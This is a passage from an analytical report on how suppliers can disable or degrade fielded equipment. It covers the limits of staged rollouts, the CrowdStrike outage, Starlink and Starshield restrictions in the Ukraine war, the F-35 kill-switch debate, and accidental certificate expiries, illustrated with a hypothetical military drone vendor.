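Armed forces have smaller fleets than software companies. If the army in the invented case sets aside 20 of its reconnaissance drones for testing, it has a more than 80% chance of missing a fault that affects one drone in a hundred. A fault would have to affect about one drone in seven for the army to have a 95% chance of seeing it in that group.

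The formula also assumes that the test machines resemble the others, and machines volunteered for testing often don't. Suppose 2% of the drones have an older radio, and the update stops every drone that has one. A random group of 300 would almost certainly include a few of these, but a group of this year's deliveries would include none. CISA's *Safe Software Deployment* (2024), a guide written with the FBI and the Australian Cyber Security Centre, tells manufacturers to consider differences in hardware, firmware, connection speed and geography as well as the number of devices.

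Somebody must also notice the failure. A crashed computer is hard to miss, but a drone that fails to recognise a person at dusk sends no error report. If staff notice only a share q of the failures, the formula becomes 1 − (1 − pq)ⁿ. With p = 1%, n = 300 and q = 10%, the chance of detection falls from 95% to 26%. This is probably the most serious practical limit for AI models, because finding a model's mistakes requires someone who knows the right answers.

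### Changes that wait for a date or a target

Strictly speaking, p is the share of machines that fail while the test is running. If a hidden change waits for a date after the test ends, that share is zero, and

P = 1 − (1 − 0)ⁿ = 0

for every value of n. Adding machines does not help. A longer test helps only if it outlasts the wait, which was about two weeks for the SolarWinds backdoor, and an attacker who knows the schedule can pick a later date.

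CrowdStrike's miscount behaved the same way by accident. Release 7.11 went through the full staged process and ran on customers' machines from February to July, but no pattern used the 21st field, so the fault could not appear no matter how many machines ran the release. Staging the content file in July would have exposed the fault because that file contained the trigger. An attacker can keep the trigger out of any file that passes through a test group, for instance by using a date or a radio message instead.

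A change aimed at specific machines is nearly as hard to catch. If it affects one drone in a fleet of 100,000, a random test group of 300 has a 0.3% chance of including that drone. Even this figure is too high, since an insider at Halden would know which drones were in the test group and could avoid targeting them.

The army could improve its chances by choosing test drones without telling Halden and setting their clocks months ahead. This would expose a simple date trigger in software that relies on the drone's own clock, but not a change triggered by a particular signal or a particular city's coordinates, unless the testers happened to reproduce them.

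### How long an urgent fix can wait

Each added stage delays the update for some drones. Suppose Halden sends an update to 1% of drones, then to 10%, then to half, and finally to all of them, with a week between stages. The average drone waits about two and a half weeks. That hardly matters for a new map display, but it is a long time to leave a flaw unpatched when attackers are already using it. Exploitation often begins within days of disclosure, or even before a fix exists.

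A staged rollout can increase the danger to the drones updated last. CISA's guide warns that attackers take patches apart to find the flaws the patches repair. Once the first 1% of drones have the fix, anyone who obtains a copy can study it while the other 99% are still exposed. The guide also notes that customers who stay on N-1 for safety miss security repairs. It advises manufacturers to make their releases more reliable instead of slowing them down.

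The harm from delay also adds up. CrowdStrike sends out several content files a day, or more than a thousand a year. A customer who holds each one back for 24 hours to avoid the occasional bad file is always a day behind on new attack methods.

But even a short delay can be useful. Faults that crash machines usually show up quickly, and running the July 2024 update on a few hundred computers for an hour would very probably have revealed its fault. With an hour between Halden's stages instead of a week, the average wait is about two and a half hours. Slow or subtle faults need longer tests, so it makes sense to put every update through a short stage and keep the long stages for changes that can wait. CISA's guide leaves the speed to the manufacturer, who should weigh urgent security fixes differently from routine content. It also recommends an automatic breaker that halts a rollout when something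 goes wrong.

Many makers will want an emergency route that skips staged rollout. An insider, or a government giving the maker orders, could also use that route to put a harmful file on every drone before anyone could react. A customer who relies on staged rollout should therefore know who at the maker can declare an update urgent, and whether the customer can still refuse it.

### Going back to the last good version

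Reverting an update is easiest when the software runs in one place. A provider can restore the previous version of a hosted model on its own servers, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in 2025. When the software runs on millions of separate machines, each one has to be working well enough to accept the repair, which many were not during the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024.

A common solution is to keep the old version in a second area of memory. If the new version fails to start several times in a row, the machine automatically goes back to the old one. CrowdStrike has since added something similar. Its *One Year Later* (2025) describes a sensor that detects a crash loop and automatically puts the system into safe mode. In its guide, CISA asks manufacturers to plan in advance how to return to a previous stable state, to check that the return worked, and to take extra care where automatic rollback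 is impossible. It also suggests designing products to switch off a faulty configuration and keep running.

Some devices refuse to install software older than what they already have, because old versions with known flaws still have valid signatures. The customer can then roll back only if the maker signs the old software again under a new version number. An army that wants to undo Halden's updates on its own would have to negotiate that before it buys the drones.

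Restoring the software also does not undo what happened in the meantime. If a bad threshold made drones overlook people for a month, reverting it corrects later flights, but somebody still has to review that month's footage.

### Changes after the outage

CrowdStrike repaired the specific fault within weeks. By 27 July its build tools were checking that the number of fields matched, and it planned to offer customers a corrected sensor by 9 August that checked the length of the list before reading. It also began testing every new pattern before release and sending content out in stages. It hired two outside firms to review its code.

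Customers now have considerably more control over timing. CrowdStrike's *content_update_policy*, a manual page for administrators, describes settings for four categories of content. For each category, customers can ask for early access or take the general release with a delay of up to 72 hours. They can also fix a category at a particular version. They can pause every category except "system critical", but fixing system-critical content at one version also stops its automatic updates.

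Customers who use this control to delay sensor updates too long may lose their warranty against breaches. Mount Holyoke College, a CrowdStrike customer, tells its staff that the company recommends staying within two releases of the latest sensor to keep the warranty. The college defaults to N-1, the release before the latest, which is usually not much more than 30 days old.

Microsoft used its position as the owner of Windows to impose staged rollout on other companies. Under the terms in Microsoft's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025), security companies in its partner programme must test how they respond to incidents and follow safe deployment practices. SecurityWeek reported that they must release updates gradually, in rings, and monitor them. David Weston, a Microsoft vice president, said in CRN's *Microsoft Windows Security, Resiliency Updates* that a company that cannot meet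 the requirements loses its partner status and the access that comes with it. This probably makes another outage like CrowdStrike's less likely. It also means that Microsoft, which sells its own security software, sets conditions on how its competitors update theirs.

Another of Microsoft's measures, Quick Machine Recovery, repairs computers that cannot start. Microsoft describes these repairs as automated and remote, so technicians would no longer have to visit each machine, which would have been very useful in July 2024. But a service that can change a computer before it has fully started is itself an update pipeline, and it needs protection at least as strong as the pipeline whose failures it is meant to fix.

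Moving security products out of the kernel would limit the damage from a faulty file, because Windows could restart the failed program while the rest of the machine kept running. Microsoft planned to give some partners a private preview of the necessary tools in July 2025, and using them was optional. Channel Dive reported that the project was still at an early stage and possibly years from completion. Security products in the kernel can stop a malicious process before it does anything and are harder for malware to switch off, whereas those outside it may detect the process too late. CrowdStrike said in 2025 that kernel access was still critical, but that it would adopt alternatives that worked as well.

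Governments have mostly offered advice. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2024) wrote a guide with CISA, with contributions from CrowdStrike, Microsoft and Google, and presented it as a response to the outage. The guide recommends that manufacturers let customers control the deployment schedule, but it is voluntary. In August 2025, following an executive order on cyber security, NIST (2025) revised its main catalogue of security controls to cover the testing, deployment and management of updates. It did not change the baselines, the standard selections of controls for federal systems, so an agency that applies only its baseline has few if any new obligations.

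## Vendors disabling equipment in the Ukraine war

In the war in Ukraine, suppliers and governments have reportedly used access they already had to disable equipment on purpose, unlike the SolarWinds attackers, who broke into an update pipeline, and CrowdStrike, which crashed its customers' machines by mistake. Usually somebody changed a setting on a server, closed an account or stopped sending data, and hardly any of the cases involved new software on the machine itself. Most of the equipment was not AI, but drones that carry AI models depend on the same satellite links, data and support.

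### Locking a machine

Russian troops occupied the southern city of Melitopol in early March 2022 and emptied a John Deere farm machinery dealership over several weeks. They took 27 machines worth nearly $5 million, according to Fylyppov and Lister's CNN report, *Russians plunder $5M farm vehicles from Ukraine*. Some of the machines travelled more than 700 miles to Chechnya, tracked by their GPS equipment. The thieves could not start the combine harvesters there because someone had locked them remotely.

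Nobody has established who locked the harvesters. The Drive, a motoring site, pointed out that the reports left this out, while the trade magazine Farm Equipment credited the dealer, Agrotek, and not Deere. If a dealer with eight shops could do it, far more people than the manufacturer's own staff can disable these machines. It is also unclear when the command was sent, so the case shows only that the lock worked before the thieves could use the harvesters.

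CNN's account rests on one contact in Melitopol, whom it did not name for safety reasons. The German broadcaster DW added some support by reporting a Facebook comment from Väderstad, a Swedish firm that made some of the stolen machines. Replying to the dealer's post about the thefts, Väderstad said the machines had been locked remotely, though it may have meant only its own.

The lock may not have been permanent. CNN's contact said the thieves seemed to have found consultants in Russia who were trying to bypass it, and could sell the harvesters for parts in any case. Some American farmers already used pirated Ukrainian versions of Deere's software to get around the company's repair restrictions. A remote lock also works only if the machine receives the command. Removing a captured drone's antenna would probably block the command, but a licence that expires on a set date would still disable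 the drone.

### Refusing or cutting satellite coverage

Starlink, the satellite internet service run by Elon Musk's SpaceX, connects Ukrainian command posts, artillery units and drones. Ukraine had received more than 50,000 terminals by April 2025, according to Daily Asian Age's *Musk shuts down Starlink service as Ukraine reclaimed territory* (2025), a reprint of a Reuters investigation. SpaceX can limit the service by area, by account or by the speed at which a terminal moves.

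The best-known dispute, over Crimea in September 2022, was probably about a refusal to provide Starlink coverage rather than a shutdown. Musk's biographer Walter Isaacson wrote that Musk had ordered coverage turned off near the peninsula to prevent a Ukrainian attack on Russian ships at Sevastopol. Musk replied that Crimea had never had coverage and that he had refused a Ukrainian request to provide it. Isaacson later conceded that his account was flawed. SBS's *'Ignorance and a big ego'* (2023) reports that, according to the biography, Musk feared a "mini-Pearl Harbor" after talking to senior Russian officials. The attackers had no connection in either account, but a commander can plan around a coverage limit known in advance.

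Three people familiar with the order told Reuters that in late September 2022, during a Ukrainian counteroffensive, Elon Musk had a senior engineer cut Starlink coverage in areas including Kherson and part of Donetsk province. According to the investigation, staff deactivated at least a hundred terminals, and troops near Kherson had no warning. It also reported that surveillance drones lost their connection and that long-range artillery units that relied on Starlink to aim struggled to hit their targets. A Ukrainian military official and an adviser to the armed forces said that troops failed to encircle a Russian position at Beryslav as a result. Ukraine retook the town later in the same counteroffensive.

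This is better evidence than the Deere report because it comes from three people who knew of the order and four who experienced the blackout or knew of its effects on the troops. But only one of the three gave an exact date, 30 September, and Reuters could not determine how long the outage lasted or what prompted it. The three believed that Musk feared Russian nuclear retaliation, a fear that some senior US officials shared. SpaceX called the reporting inaccurate without saying what was wrong with it.

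### Registering terminals to exclude Russian users

In early 2026 SpaceX helped Ukraine by restricting Starlink. Russian forces had been buying smuggled terminals and mounting them on drones. Meduza's *How Ukraine's military uses Starlink* (2026) describes how Rubikon, a special unit of the Russian defence ministry, used live video to steer drones into vehicles on the highway from Pokrovsk to Dnipro, a main Ukrainian supply route. SpaceX responded with a speed limit that cuts off terminals on flying drones but not those in trenches.

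On 2 February, the Ukrainian cabinet next approved a whitelist, a register of permitted terminals, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine launches verification of Starlink terminals* (2026). Ukraine decided who belonged on the list, and SpaceX enforced it. Kolomychenko (2026), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, reported that SpaceX began deactivating terminals in Ukraine that their owners had not registered through either DELTA, a Ukrainian military platform, or Diia, the government's app for public services.

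By 5 February Russian troops were reporting mass disruptions. bne IntelliNews' *Ukraine says Russian frontline activity drops after Starlink terminals blocked* (2026) cites a source in Ukraine's General Staff who said that Russian attacks had decreased in some areas. Serhiy Beskrestnov, an adviser to the defence minister, went further, saying that Russian units had "lost all control". Both had reason to exaggerate. Russian military channels quoted by The Insider independently confirm that the terminals stopped working, and one predicted that assault groups would suffer most. These reports do not establish how much the fighting slowed.

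Some Ukrainians lost their connection too. Many units used privately bought terminals, which went offline if their owners had not registered them in time. The government updated the list once a day, according to UNN's *Whitelisted Starlinks are working*, so even units that registered promptly could have to wait.

Kolomychenko argues that Russia can replace Starlink. Russia is already building its own satellite network, Rassvet, which no foreign company could switch off. *Russia is building Starlink no foreign company can switch off* (Katola, 2026) reports that Ukraine has named 49 Russian and Belarusian firms involved in the work. Cutting off an enemy may work well only once, since it gives the enemy a strong reason to stop using the supplier.

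### The speed limit on Ukraine's own drones

Ukrainian forces were exempt from the speed limit because they used special accounts on Starshield, the military version of Starlink. In October 2026 the exemption stopped working properly. The change came overnight, without warning, and forced troops to cancel combat missions, according to The Record's *Ukraine says Elon Musk's Starshield service restored after restrictions disrupted drone missions*. Militarnyi's *Restrictions on Starlink* (2026) reports that connections dropped at speeds between 72 and 161 km/h, depending on the unit and drone type, and that the threshold rose to 160 km/h on 15 October. Meduza instead reports a limit of 160 km/h first and a lower one the next day.

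Full service returned by 24 October. CBS News' *Ukraine says it regained full use of Starlink* reports the defence minister's statement that terminals were again holding a stable connection while moving at more than 250 mph (about 400 km/h).

The limit affected some missions far more than others. A slow reconnaissance drone can work at under 160 km/h, but an interceptor needs to be faster than the drone it chases. When Ukraine reported a new limit of 161 km/h in November, President Volodymyr Zelensky said that interceptors could no longer reach Russia's jet-powered attack drones in time. In *Ukraine Says Starshield Disruptions Are Back As U.S. Negotiators Meet With Putin* (Altman, 2026), military analyst Rob Lee said that some strike drones had to fly more slowly than necessary and that Russia was shooting down more of them. Whoever sets a single number, such as this speed limit or the detection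 threshold on Halden's quadcopters, can make one kind of mission fail while the rest of the fleet appears to work normally.

Who ordered the limit on Ukraine's Starshield service is still in dispute. Two US officials and a Western official told Reuters that the order came from inside the White House, according to The Straits Times' *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* (2026). At the time, Washington was pressing Ukraine to stop attacking Russian oil refineries. A senior US official said the president had never made such a request. Musk said that the US military or the president decides any limits on Starshield. Five days later, Reuters' *Musk ordered slowdown of Starlink service used by Ukraine’s military, WSJ reports* (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that Musk had given the order himself, and sources told CBS News the same. The defence secretary,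 Pete Hegseth, suggested that SpaceX could restrict the service under its terms of use. President Trump denied responsibility and doubted that Musk was responsible, according to the headline of Arhirova's *'It wasn’t me, and I don’t think it was Elon'* (2026).

Kirill Lyukov, who runs the drone programme of a Ukrainian charity, told Militarnyi that he could not rule out a software glitch. He doubted that a speed limit would protect Russian refineries, since Ukrainian forces could not use Starlink in Russia anyway. His figures give the glitch theory some support. Ordinary terminals lost their connection at an average of just over 70 km/h, and at least three military units reported regular losses at 75 km/h, which is roughly what would happen if SpaceX's system had stopped recognising the special accounts. Such a glitch would not explain the later limit of 160 km/h, and somebody could also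 have removed the exemption deliberately.

SpaceX's records could settle much of this, but no outside investigator is known to have seen them. Nine senators asked the Pentagon's inspector general to investigate, but he declined, calling the disruptions a contractual matter for the Air Force and Space Force, according to ABC News' *Pentagon inspector general declines to investigate Starlink disruptions in Ukraine* (2026). On 13 November senior members of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee (2026) told Musk to preserve all network logs, configuration changes and software instructions, and the names of the people who authorised them. They also asked him to say by 30 November who had directed the restrictions.

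The November dispute is, if anything, less clear. *Elon Musk accuses Ukraine of being 'untruthful' about Starshield disruptions* (Dent, 2026) reports that SpaceX told Altman that Ukraine's claim was false and that there had been "no change", and that Musk called Zelensky untruthful. *Who capped Ukraine's Starshield?* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that by 2 December Kyiv was saying that SpaceX had cited a technical issue, while Musk said he had restricted only Starlink. Germany reportedly pays for Ukraine's Starshield contract, which runs until April 2027, but none of the competing accounts gives Germany a part in the decision.

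### Withholding data and support

The US government suspended arms deliveries to Ukraine, and then intelligence sharing, in March 2025 after a public argument between Trump and Zelensky in the Oval Office. The satellite company Maxar confirmed that the government had also suspended Ukrainian accounts in a US programme that provides commercial satellite images. The government lifted the pause on 11 March, after talks in Saudi Arabia. It had lasted little more than a week.

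The decision in this case is the best documented of those covered here, because officials announced it openly and said who had made it. Its effects on the battlefield are harder to measure. Closing an account stops new images at once, but planners can still use the ones they have already downloaded, and Ukraine also had other sources. How quickly an image goes out of date depends on what it shows, so a week-old picture of a bridge is still useful when one of a truck convoy is not.

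The press reported in the same week that the United States had also stopped supporting the electronic jammers on Ukraine's F-16 fighters. These jammers recognise enemy radars from a stored library of their signals and choose a response to each. In 2024 a US Air Force squadron had announced that it had helped reprogram them for Ukraine, working with Denmark and Norway. Without that help the jammers would still work, but their library would go out of date and they would become less effective as Russia changed its radars. A pilot would probably not notice the difference after a week, but after a year it could be fatal. The army's vision model would go out of date in the same way if Halden stopped sending new versions.

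### Attacking the distributor

Russian forces fly large numbers of small civilian drones made by the Chinese company DJI. DJI's software restricts where the drones may fly and can broadcast data that exposes the operator's position. Russian programmers therefore wrote replacement firmware, known as "1001", which removes such restrictions. Technicians near the front load it onto drones from special terminals that connect to the developers' servers.

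In July 2025 the developers announced that unidentified attackers had broken into those servers. They said the attackers disabled the terminals and displayed false messages on them but did not alter the firmware. If so, drones that already had the firmware could keep flying, and the attack interrupted only the preparation of new ones. Almost everything known about the breach comes from the developers, who would not have wanted to frighten their users and might not have been able to tell whether a careful intruder had changed a file.

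The Russian units had escaped DJI's control over their drones by installing another supplier's firmware, but they then depended on that supplier's servers. The attackers therefore did not need to find or jam any drones at the front.

### Whether the F-35 has a kill switch

The pause of March 2025 alarmed European governments that had bought or ordered the American F-35 fighter. A spokesman for the German arms company Hensoldt told the newspaper *Bild* that a kill switch, a hidden way to disable the aircraft remotely, was more than a rumour. He gave no technical evidence, and said it would be much easier to ground the aircraft through the mission planning system.

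The Pentagon's F-35 office answered that there was no kill switch. The manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, said it delivers all the infrastructure and data customers need to sustain the aircraft. Belgium's chief of defence said the F-35 was not a remote-controlled aircraft, and the Swiss defence ministry also rejected the idea that another country could block its jets.

No public evidence contradicts them. Installing a hidden switch would also be risky for the United States, since an enemy might find it and its discovery could ruin export sales. But most buyers cannot check for one themselves, because the United States has not given them the aircraft's source code. Their governments were relying on contracts, tests and the word of the aircraft's builders.

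The United States hardly needs a switch in any case. F-35 operators depend on it for four things:

- Mission data files tell the aircraft's sensors how to recognise radars and other threats. Laboratories in the United States prepare them for most operators, some with the operators' own staff. An aircraft with an old file takes off normally but may not identify a new air-defence radar.
- A logistics network, which is moving from a system called ALIS to its successor, ODIN, keeps track of maintenance and parts. An air force can work without the connection for a while, but with growing difficulty.
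- New software versions repair faults and allow the aircraft to carry new weapons.
- Spare parts come from a shared international pool that the US government manages.

Withholding spare parts would probably ground the most aircraft, but it would take time, because jets would stop flying only as components wore out, and mechanics could take parts from some to keep others in the air. Rasmus Jarlov, who chaired the Danish parliament's defence committee, wrote in March 2025 that he could not know whether a kill switch existed, but that the United States could disable the aircraft simply by stopping the supply of spare parts. He said he regretted his part in Denmark's decision to buy them.

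Israel negotiated more independence than other buyers and can run some of its own software on its F-35s. In February 2026 Gijs Tuinman, the Dutch state secretary for defence, suggested that a user could "jailbreak" an F-35 like an iPhone, bypassing the maker's software restrictions. Even if Dutch engineers did this, they would still need someone to make the parts and collect the radar data.

### Protection against theft, or a veto

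People who favour remote control over equipment can point to Melitopol. DW notes that insurers recommend tracking for farm machinery and that many manufacturers now sell software that disables stolen vehicles. The case for remote control is stronger for weapons, because an army that captures a drone can use it against its former owner, study it or sell it. The February 2026 whitelist let Ukraine deal with thousands of terminals that it could not have physically recovered.

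Some suppliers also think they are responsible for what customers do with their products. SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, said in 2023 that the company had never intended Ukraine to use Starlink "for offensive purposes" and had taken steps to prevent it. If Musk did cut coverage over Kherson because he feared nuclear war, he was trying to prevent something much worse than a failed encirclement.

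Critics object to one person making that judgement. Martha Lane Fox, a member of Britain's House of Lords, said that control of Starlink "rests solely with Musk, allowing his whims to dictate access to vital infrastructure". Critics of Deere's repair restrictions similarly warn that the company could disable vehicles for any reason. The US government has had the same worry about one of its own suppliers, Anthropic, in their dispute over the AI model Claude. Moving control from a company to a government does not remove the problem for a foreign customer. According to the senators' letter, the Pentagon bought Starshield partly because it wanted firmer government control of communications, but Ukraine's drones still lost their connections.

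Both sides are describing the same technical ability. SpaceX's speed limit stopped Russian drones in February and, whether by order or by accident, Ukrainian ones in October. The important difference was who had to agree. In February the Ukrainian government drew up the list and SpaceX applied it, so the army using the service had a say in who lost it. In October Ukrainian officials spent two days calling Washington to find out what had happened. A customer could ask for advance notice, a named person who can authorise restrictions, and a log that both the customer and the vendor can read. These measures would not physically prevent a cutoff, but they would make one harder to deny.

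An army can also reduce what it loses when a link fails by using drones that find and follow targets with an onboard model. These drones rely less on satellites than drones steered by live video, but they depend more on whoever updates the model and may be harder to recall or correct once they lose contact. Ukraine is developing its own satellite communications, but Altman reports that even Ukrainian officials do not expect them to come close to replacing SpaceX's.

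### Cases that stay secret

The known cases are those in which something stopped working suddenly and someone was willing to talk about it. Ukraine publicised the Starshield limits partly to get them lifted, but a government that depends on a supplier may prefer to complain in private. As with attacks through updates, the public cases are therefore only a minimum count, and they probably underrepresent slow and partial restrictions.

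The reported order over Kherson did not become public for almost three years. In March 2025, four months before Reuters published its investigation, Musk wrote "we would never do such a thing" about cutting off Ukraine. Soldiers who lost their connection in 2022 could not tell whether the cause was a fault, sabotage or a decision by SpaceX. After the cyberattack on Viasat earlier that year, they had good reason to suspect Russia. Ukrainian officials who called the Pentagon during the outage got few explanations.

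## Expired certificates and licence checks

The John Deere harvesters from Melitopol would not start because somebody had locked them remotely. In latent disablement, the software stops without a command when its permission to run expires. The best-documented cases are accidents in phone networks, web browsers and television accessories, but a weapons supplier could use the same mechanism deliberately.

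### How permission runs out

A digital certificate is a short file stating that a public key belongs to a certain holder between two dates. A higher authority signs it, and that authority has a certificate of its own, and so on up to a root certificate that the maker builds into the machine. A file signed under such a chain passes the check only if

startᵢ ≤ clock ≤ endᵢ for every certificate i in the chain

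so the chain fails at the earliest end date in it, even if the other certificates have years left. The machine needs only its own clock to decide that a certificate has expired.

A licence check needs a connection to the supplier's server, which periodically confirms that the customer may still use the software. Each confirmation lets the machine run for another hour, month or year. If the next one doesn't arrive before that period ends, the machine stops. The heartbeat that Google requires from its on-site Gemini machines works this way, with a limit of 30 minutes.

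A revocation list names keys or files that machines must no longer accept, usually because someone has stolen the key or found a flaw in the file. When the supplier adds an entry, every machine that receives the new list stops running whatever the entry covers. Some systems refuse to run if their copy of the list is too old, so a supplier can stop them by not publishing a new one.

A controller can disable a machine by letting its certificate or licence expire. Adding an entry to a revocation list is much like sending a kill command, since somebody has to act and the machine has to receive the result. With an expiry, the customer has no command to log or block, and disconnecting the machine from the network makes things worse because it also blocks renewal. As with withheld maintenance, outsiders will find it hard to tell a deliberate lapse from an oversight or a bankruptcy.

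### Three accidental expiries

At 4:30 a.m. British time on 6 December 2018, a certificate expired in software that the Swedish company Ericsson had sold to mobile operators. The British operator O2 lost its data services, affecting all 25 million of its direct customers. In Japan, SoftBank (2018) detected a malfunction in all of its Ericsson packet switches at 1:39 p.m. Japanese time, nine minutes after O2's outage began. Ericsson told SoftBank that the same software had failed at the same time at other carriers in 11 countries. Ericsson's *Update on software issue impacting certain customers* (2018), published that day, attributed the failure to an expired certificate in two versions of the software.

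SoftBank had used the software for nine months, so a staged rollout of any ordinary length would have missed the fault. Ericsson had written the certificate into the program itself, so operators could not simply install a new one. SoftBank recovered by going back to an older version. O2 and Ericsson took about 12 hours to find a fix and almost 23 to restore everything, according to *O2 network outage* (2019), the British regulator Ofcom's account of its investigation. They brought services back in phases because reconnecting everyone at once could have overloaded the network.

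Ofcom cleared O2. The company had tested the software, but Ericsson had never told it about the built-in certificate. Ofcom also concluded that further precautions would not have been technically or commercially feasible. That conclusion seems generous, because running a test system with its clock set a year ahead would probably have exposed the fault, although O2 had no particular reason to try it.

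Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, knew that one of its certificates was about to expire in May 2019. Almost all of the more than 15,000 Firefox add-ons, small programs that block advertisements or manage tabs, depended on it. *Firefox Add-On Outage Technical Report* (Saint-Andre and Miller, 2019) traces the outage to a misunderstanding between teams. The staff who managed signatures had reason to believe that the browser ignored expiry dates. It ignored them for the lowest certificate in each chain but still checked the one above. Mozilla's *Add-Ons Outage Post-Mortem Result* (2019) acknowledges that the company's test plan did not cover expiry or future dates in general.

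Mozilla's *Technical Details on the Recent Firefox Add-on Outage* (2019) describes the repair. Each copy of Firefox rechecks its add-ons about once a day, at its own time, so the failures spread gradually. Mozilla quickly sent out a change that suspended the checks for browsers that had not yet reached theirs. It then issued a new certificate with the same name and public key as the old one, which made the existing signatures valid again without re-signing the add-ons. The new certificate had to be signed with the root key, which Mozilla kept in an offline device, so an engineer had to drive to it.

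Mozilla sent out the repair in less than nine hours, and it took another 6 to 12 hours to reach most users. It went through a channel meant for research studies, so people who had turned that channel off had to wait for a new version of the browser. One new certificate restored add-ons for millions of people. If Mozilla had chosen not to issue it, those people would have needed a different browser or a modified copy of Firefox.

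Google's older Chromecasts, which play video and music from a phone on a television or loudspeaker, failed on 9 March 2025. Bitdefender's *Chromecast chaos* attributes the failure to a ten-year certificate that nobody seems to have renewed. According to Slashdot's *As Chromecast Outage Drags On, Fix Could Be Days To Weeks Away*, Google's apps no longer trusted the devices, but unofficial apps such as VLC could still use them.

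Many owners tried a factory reset, the usual advice for a faulty device, and then could not set their Chromecasts up again. According to notices on its support forum, Google (2025) began a repair on 13 March, and an app update for the reset devices reached everyone on 20 March, 11 days after the failure. One owner on the forum pointed out that a reset Chromecast could be set up by turning the date back to 8 March. Bitdefender reports that the repair moved the devices to a certificate authority valid until 2045.

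An expiry announced in advance can also force customers to accept an update. Mozilla's *Root certificate will expire on 14 March* (2025) warned that add-ons would stop working in Firefox versions older than 128, apart from one long-term release. A reader replied that they still used an add-on compatible with version 51. People in that position had to accept every other change in the new version to get the new certificate, or lose their add-ons.

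### Trains in Poland and cars in Russia

In the accidents, the companies wanted their products to work and said so publicly. The cause is harder to establish when the supplier may have had a reason to stop the equipment.

Several Impuls trains made by the Polish company Newag would not start after SPS, an independent workshop, took them in for inspection. RAILTARGET, a railway news site, reports that a working train sent to tow one of them also stopped after staff coupled the two together. With more than half of the trains out of service, the Lower Silesian Railway had to change its timetable and find replacements. Newag said that a "safety system" had blocked the trains, but the 20,000 pages of documentation did not mention one. SPS, which faced contractual penalties of several thousand złoty a day, hired the security research group Dragon Sector.

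The researchers extracted the trains' control software and reported finding hidden locks. Some disabled a train after it had stood still for days, in certain versions only at the coordinates of competitors' workshops, and at least one depended on a calendar date. Newag denies installing them. According to Woźniak, in *Newag admits*, the company sued SPS and the researchers in Warsaw for almost six million złoty (about €1.4 million), the case opened on 28 August 2024, and Newag has conceded that the researchers did not modify the trains' software. Krechetov and Savenkova (2024), in *Litigation over IT scandal involving Newag trains begins*, report that the company alleges defamation as well as copyright infringement.

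Newag's *Biala ksiega chronologia* (2025), the company's account of the dispute, argues that only an authorised holder of software may decompile it. It says that neither the researchers nor SPS qualified, and nor did the railway, because it had never bought a licence for the control software. A court could rule on that question without deciding who wrote the locks. If Newag's argument succeeds, an army that buys drones without a licence for their software might break the law by looking for hidden expiry dates.

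There is much less evidence about the Porsches that stopped working in Russia in late November 2025. The Moscow Times' *Hundreds of Porsche Owners in Russia Unable to Start Cars* (2025) reports that engines shut down after the cars' alarm modules lost their satellite link. Briefly's *Porsche panic in Russia as cars mysteriously bricked* cites the dealership chain Rolf as saying that the modules treated the lost link as a theft and immobilised the cars. A Rolf representative said the shutdown might have been deliberate, but no evidence of this has emerged.

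Jamming, a technical fault, a lapsed satellite contract or a deliberate cutoff could each have broken the link, and the driver would have noticed no difference. The range of affected cars is also uncertain. The Moscow Times reports that all engine types were affected, while ThaiCERT's *Porsche outage in Russia highlights security risks in connected vehicles* (2025) mentions only combustion engines. Some owners got their cars going by disabling or rebooting the module. An immobiliser that responds to a lost signal as it would to theft works like a very strict licence check, and anyone who can interrupt the signal can stop the car.

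### Secure Boot keeps running

Microsoft chose the opposite behaviour for a much larger expiry. Secure Boot, a PC firmware feature that checks the signatures of software that runs before Windows starts, depends on certificates that Microsoft issued in 2011. These began to expire in June 2026, with more following until October. According to Microsoft's *When Secure Boot certificates expire on Windows devices* (2026), a computer without the replacements "will still start and operate normally" after the old certificates expire. Microsoft made this forecast in February, and it is credible because PC firmware generally ignores expiry dates when it checks startup software.

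Such a computer can no longer receive some later protections. Microsoft's *Windows Secure Boot certificate expiration and CA updates* explains that the firmware holds lists of allowed and forbidden signers, and that anyone with a key exchange key can change both. Microsoft and some hardware makers hold such keys. According to Eclypsium, a security company that sells tools for finding affected machines, once the certificate for Microsoft's old key expires, new revocations can't reach a machine that lacks the new key. An attacker could then start that machine with an old, flawed program that newer machines reject.

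Most supported computers get the new certificates through Windows updates, but some also need new firmware from the manufacturer, Notebookcheck reports. Computers that still run Windows 10 without paid support will not receive them, according to Pureinfotech's *Microsoft explains the security risks of Secure Boot certificates expiring in 2026*. Nothing visible changes when the old certificates expire, so the owners of these computers are unlikely to notice, and a lack of complaints since June is poor evidence that the replacement went well.

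### Why designers want an end date

If signed version lists never expire, an attacker can keep a machine on old software without forging anything, which is called a freeze attack. Suppose an intruder controls the server that sends Halden's drones the signed list of current software versions. Halden publishes a fix for a flaw in the radio, but the intruder keeps sending last month's list. Its signature is genuine, so the drones accept it and do not install the fix. The Update Framework, a widely used design for update systems, counters this attack by putting an end date on the signed list. If each list is valid for L days, the intruder can hide a new version for at most L days before the drones detect that their list has expired.

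An end date also limits how long a stolen key can be used. Halden can revoke the key as soon as it discovers the theft, but the revocation has to reach each drone, and Halden may not discover the theft for months. The SolarWinds attackers had a backdoor in customers' networks for most of a year before anyone found it. An end date works even if nobody knows about the theft and the drone has no connection. It is less useful against an intruder in the build system, because Halden will keep renewing certificates for a pipeline it believes is secure.

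### Sixty days without a network

Suppose Halden's drones will not take off without a valid certificate, and the army sends some of them to a unit that has no network for 60 days. If a certificate lasts L days and is already a days old when contact ends, a drone cut off for D days is grounded for

max(0, D − (L − a)) days

| Validity of the certificate | Age when contact ends | Drone stops after | Days grounded |
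|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | New | 30 days | 30 |
| 30 days | 20 days | 10 days | 50 |
| 1 year | New | Does not stop | 0 |
| 1 year | 320 days | 45 days | 15 |

The 30-day limit grounds every drone for at least 30 of the 60 days. Under the one-year limit, the result depends on when Halden renews the certificates. If the drones get a new certificate every day while they are connected, all of them will fly for the full 60 days. If Halden renews each certificate only when it expires, and the expiry dates are spread evenly over the year, about 16% of the drones (60/365) will stop during the 60 days. If all the drones share one certificate, as nearly all Firefox add-ons did, they will all stop on the same day or none will.

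The longer limit is worse for security. If a thief copies a signing key on the day Halden certifies it, the thief can sign acceptable files for up to a year instead of 30 days, and a captured drone stays usable for just as long. But the shorter limit gives the enemy another way to ground the fleet, since jamming the unit's links for 30 days has the same effect as Halden refusing to renew.

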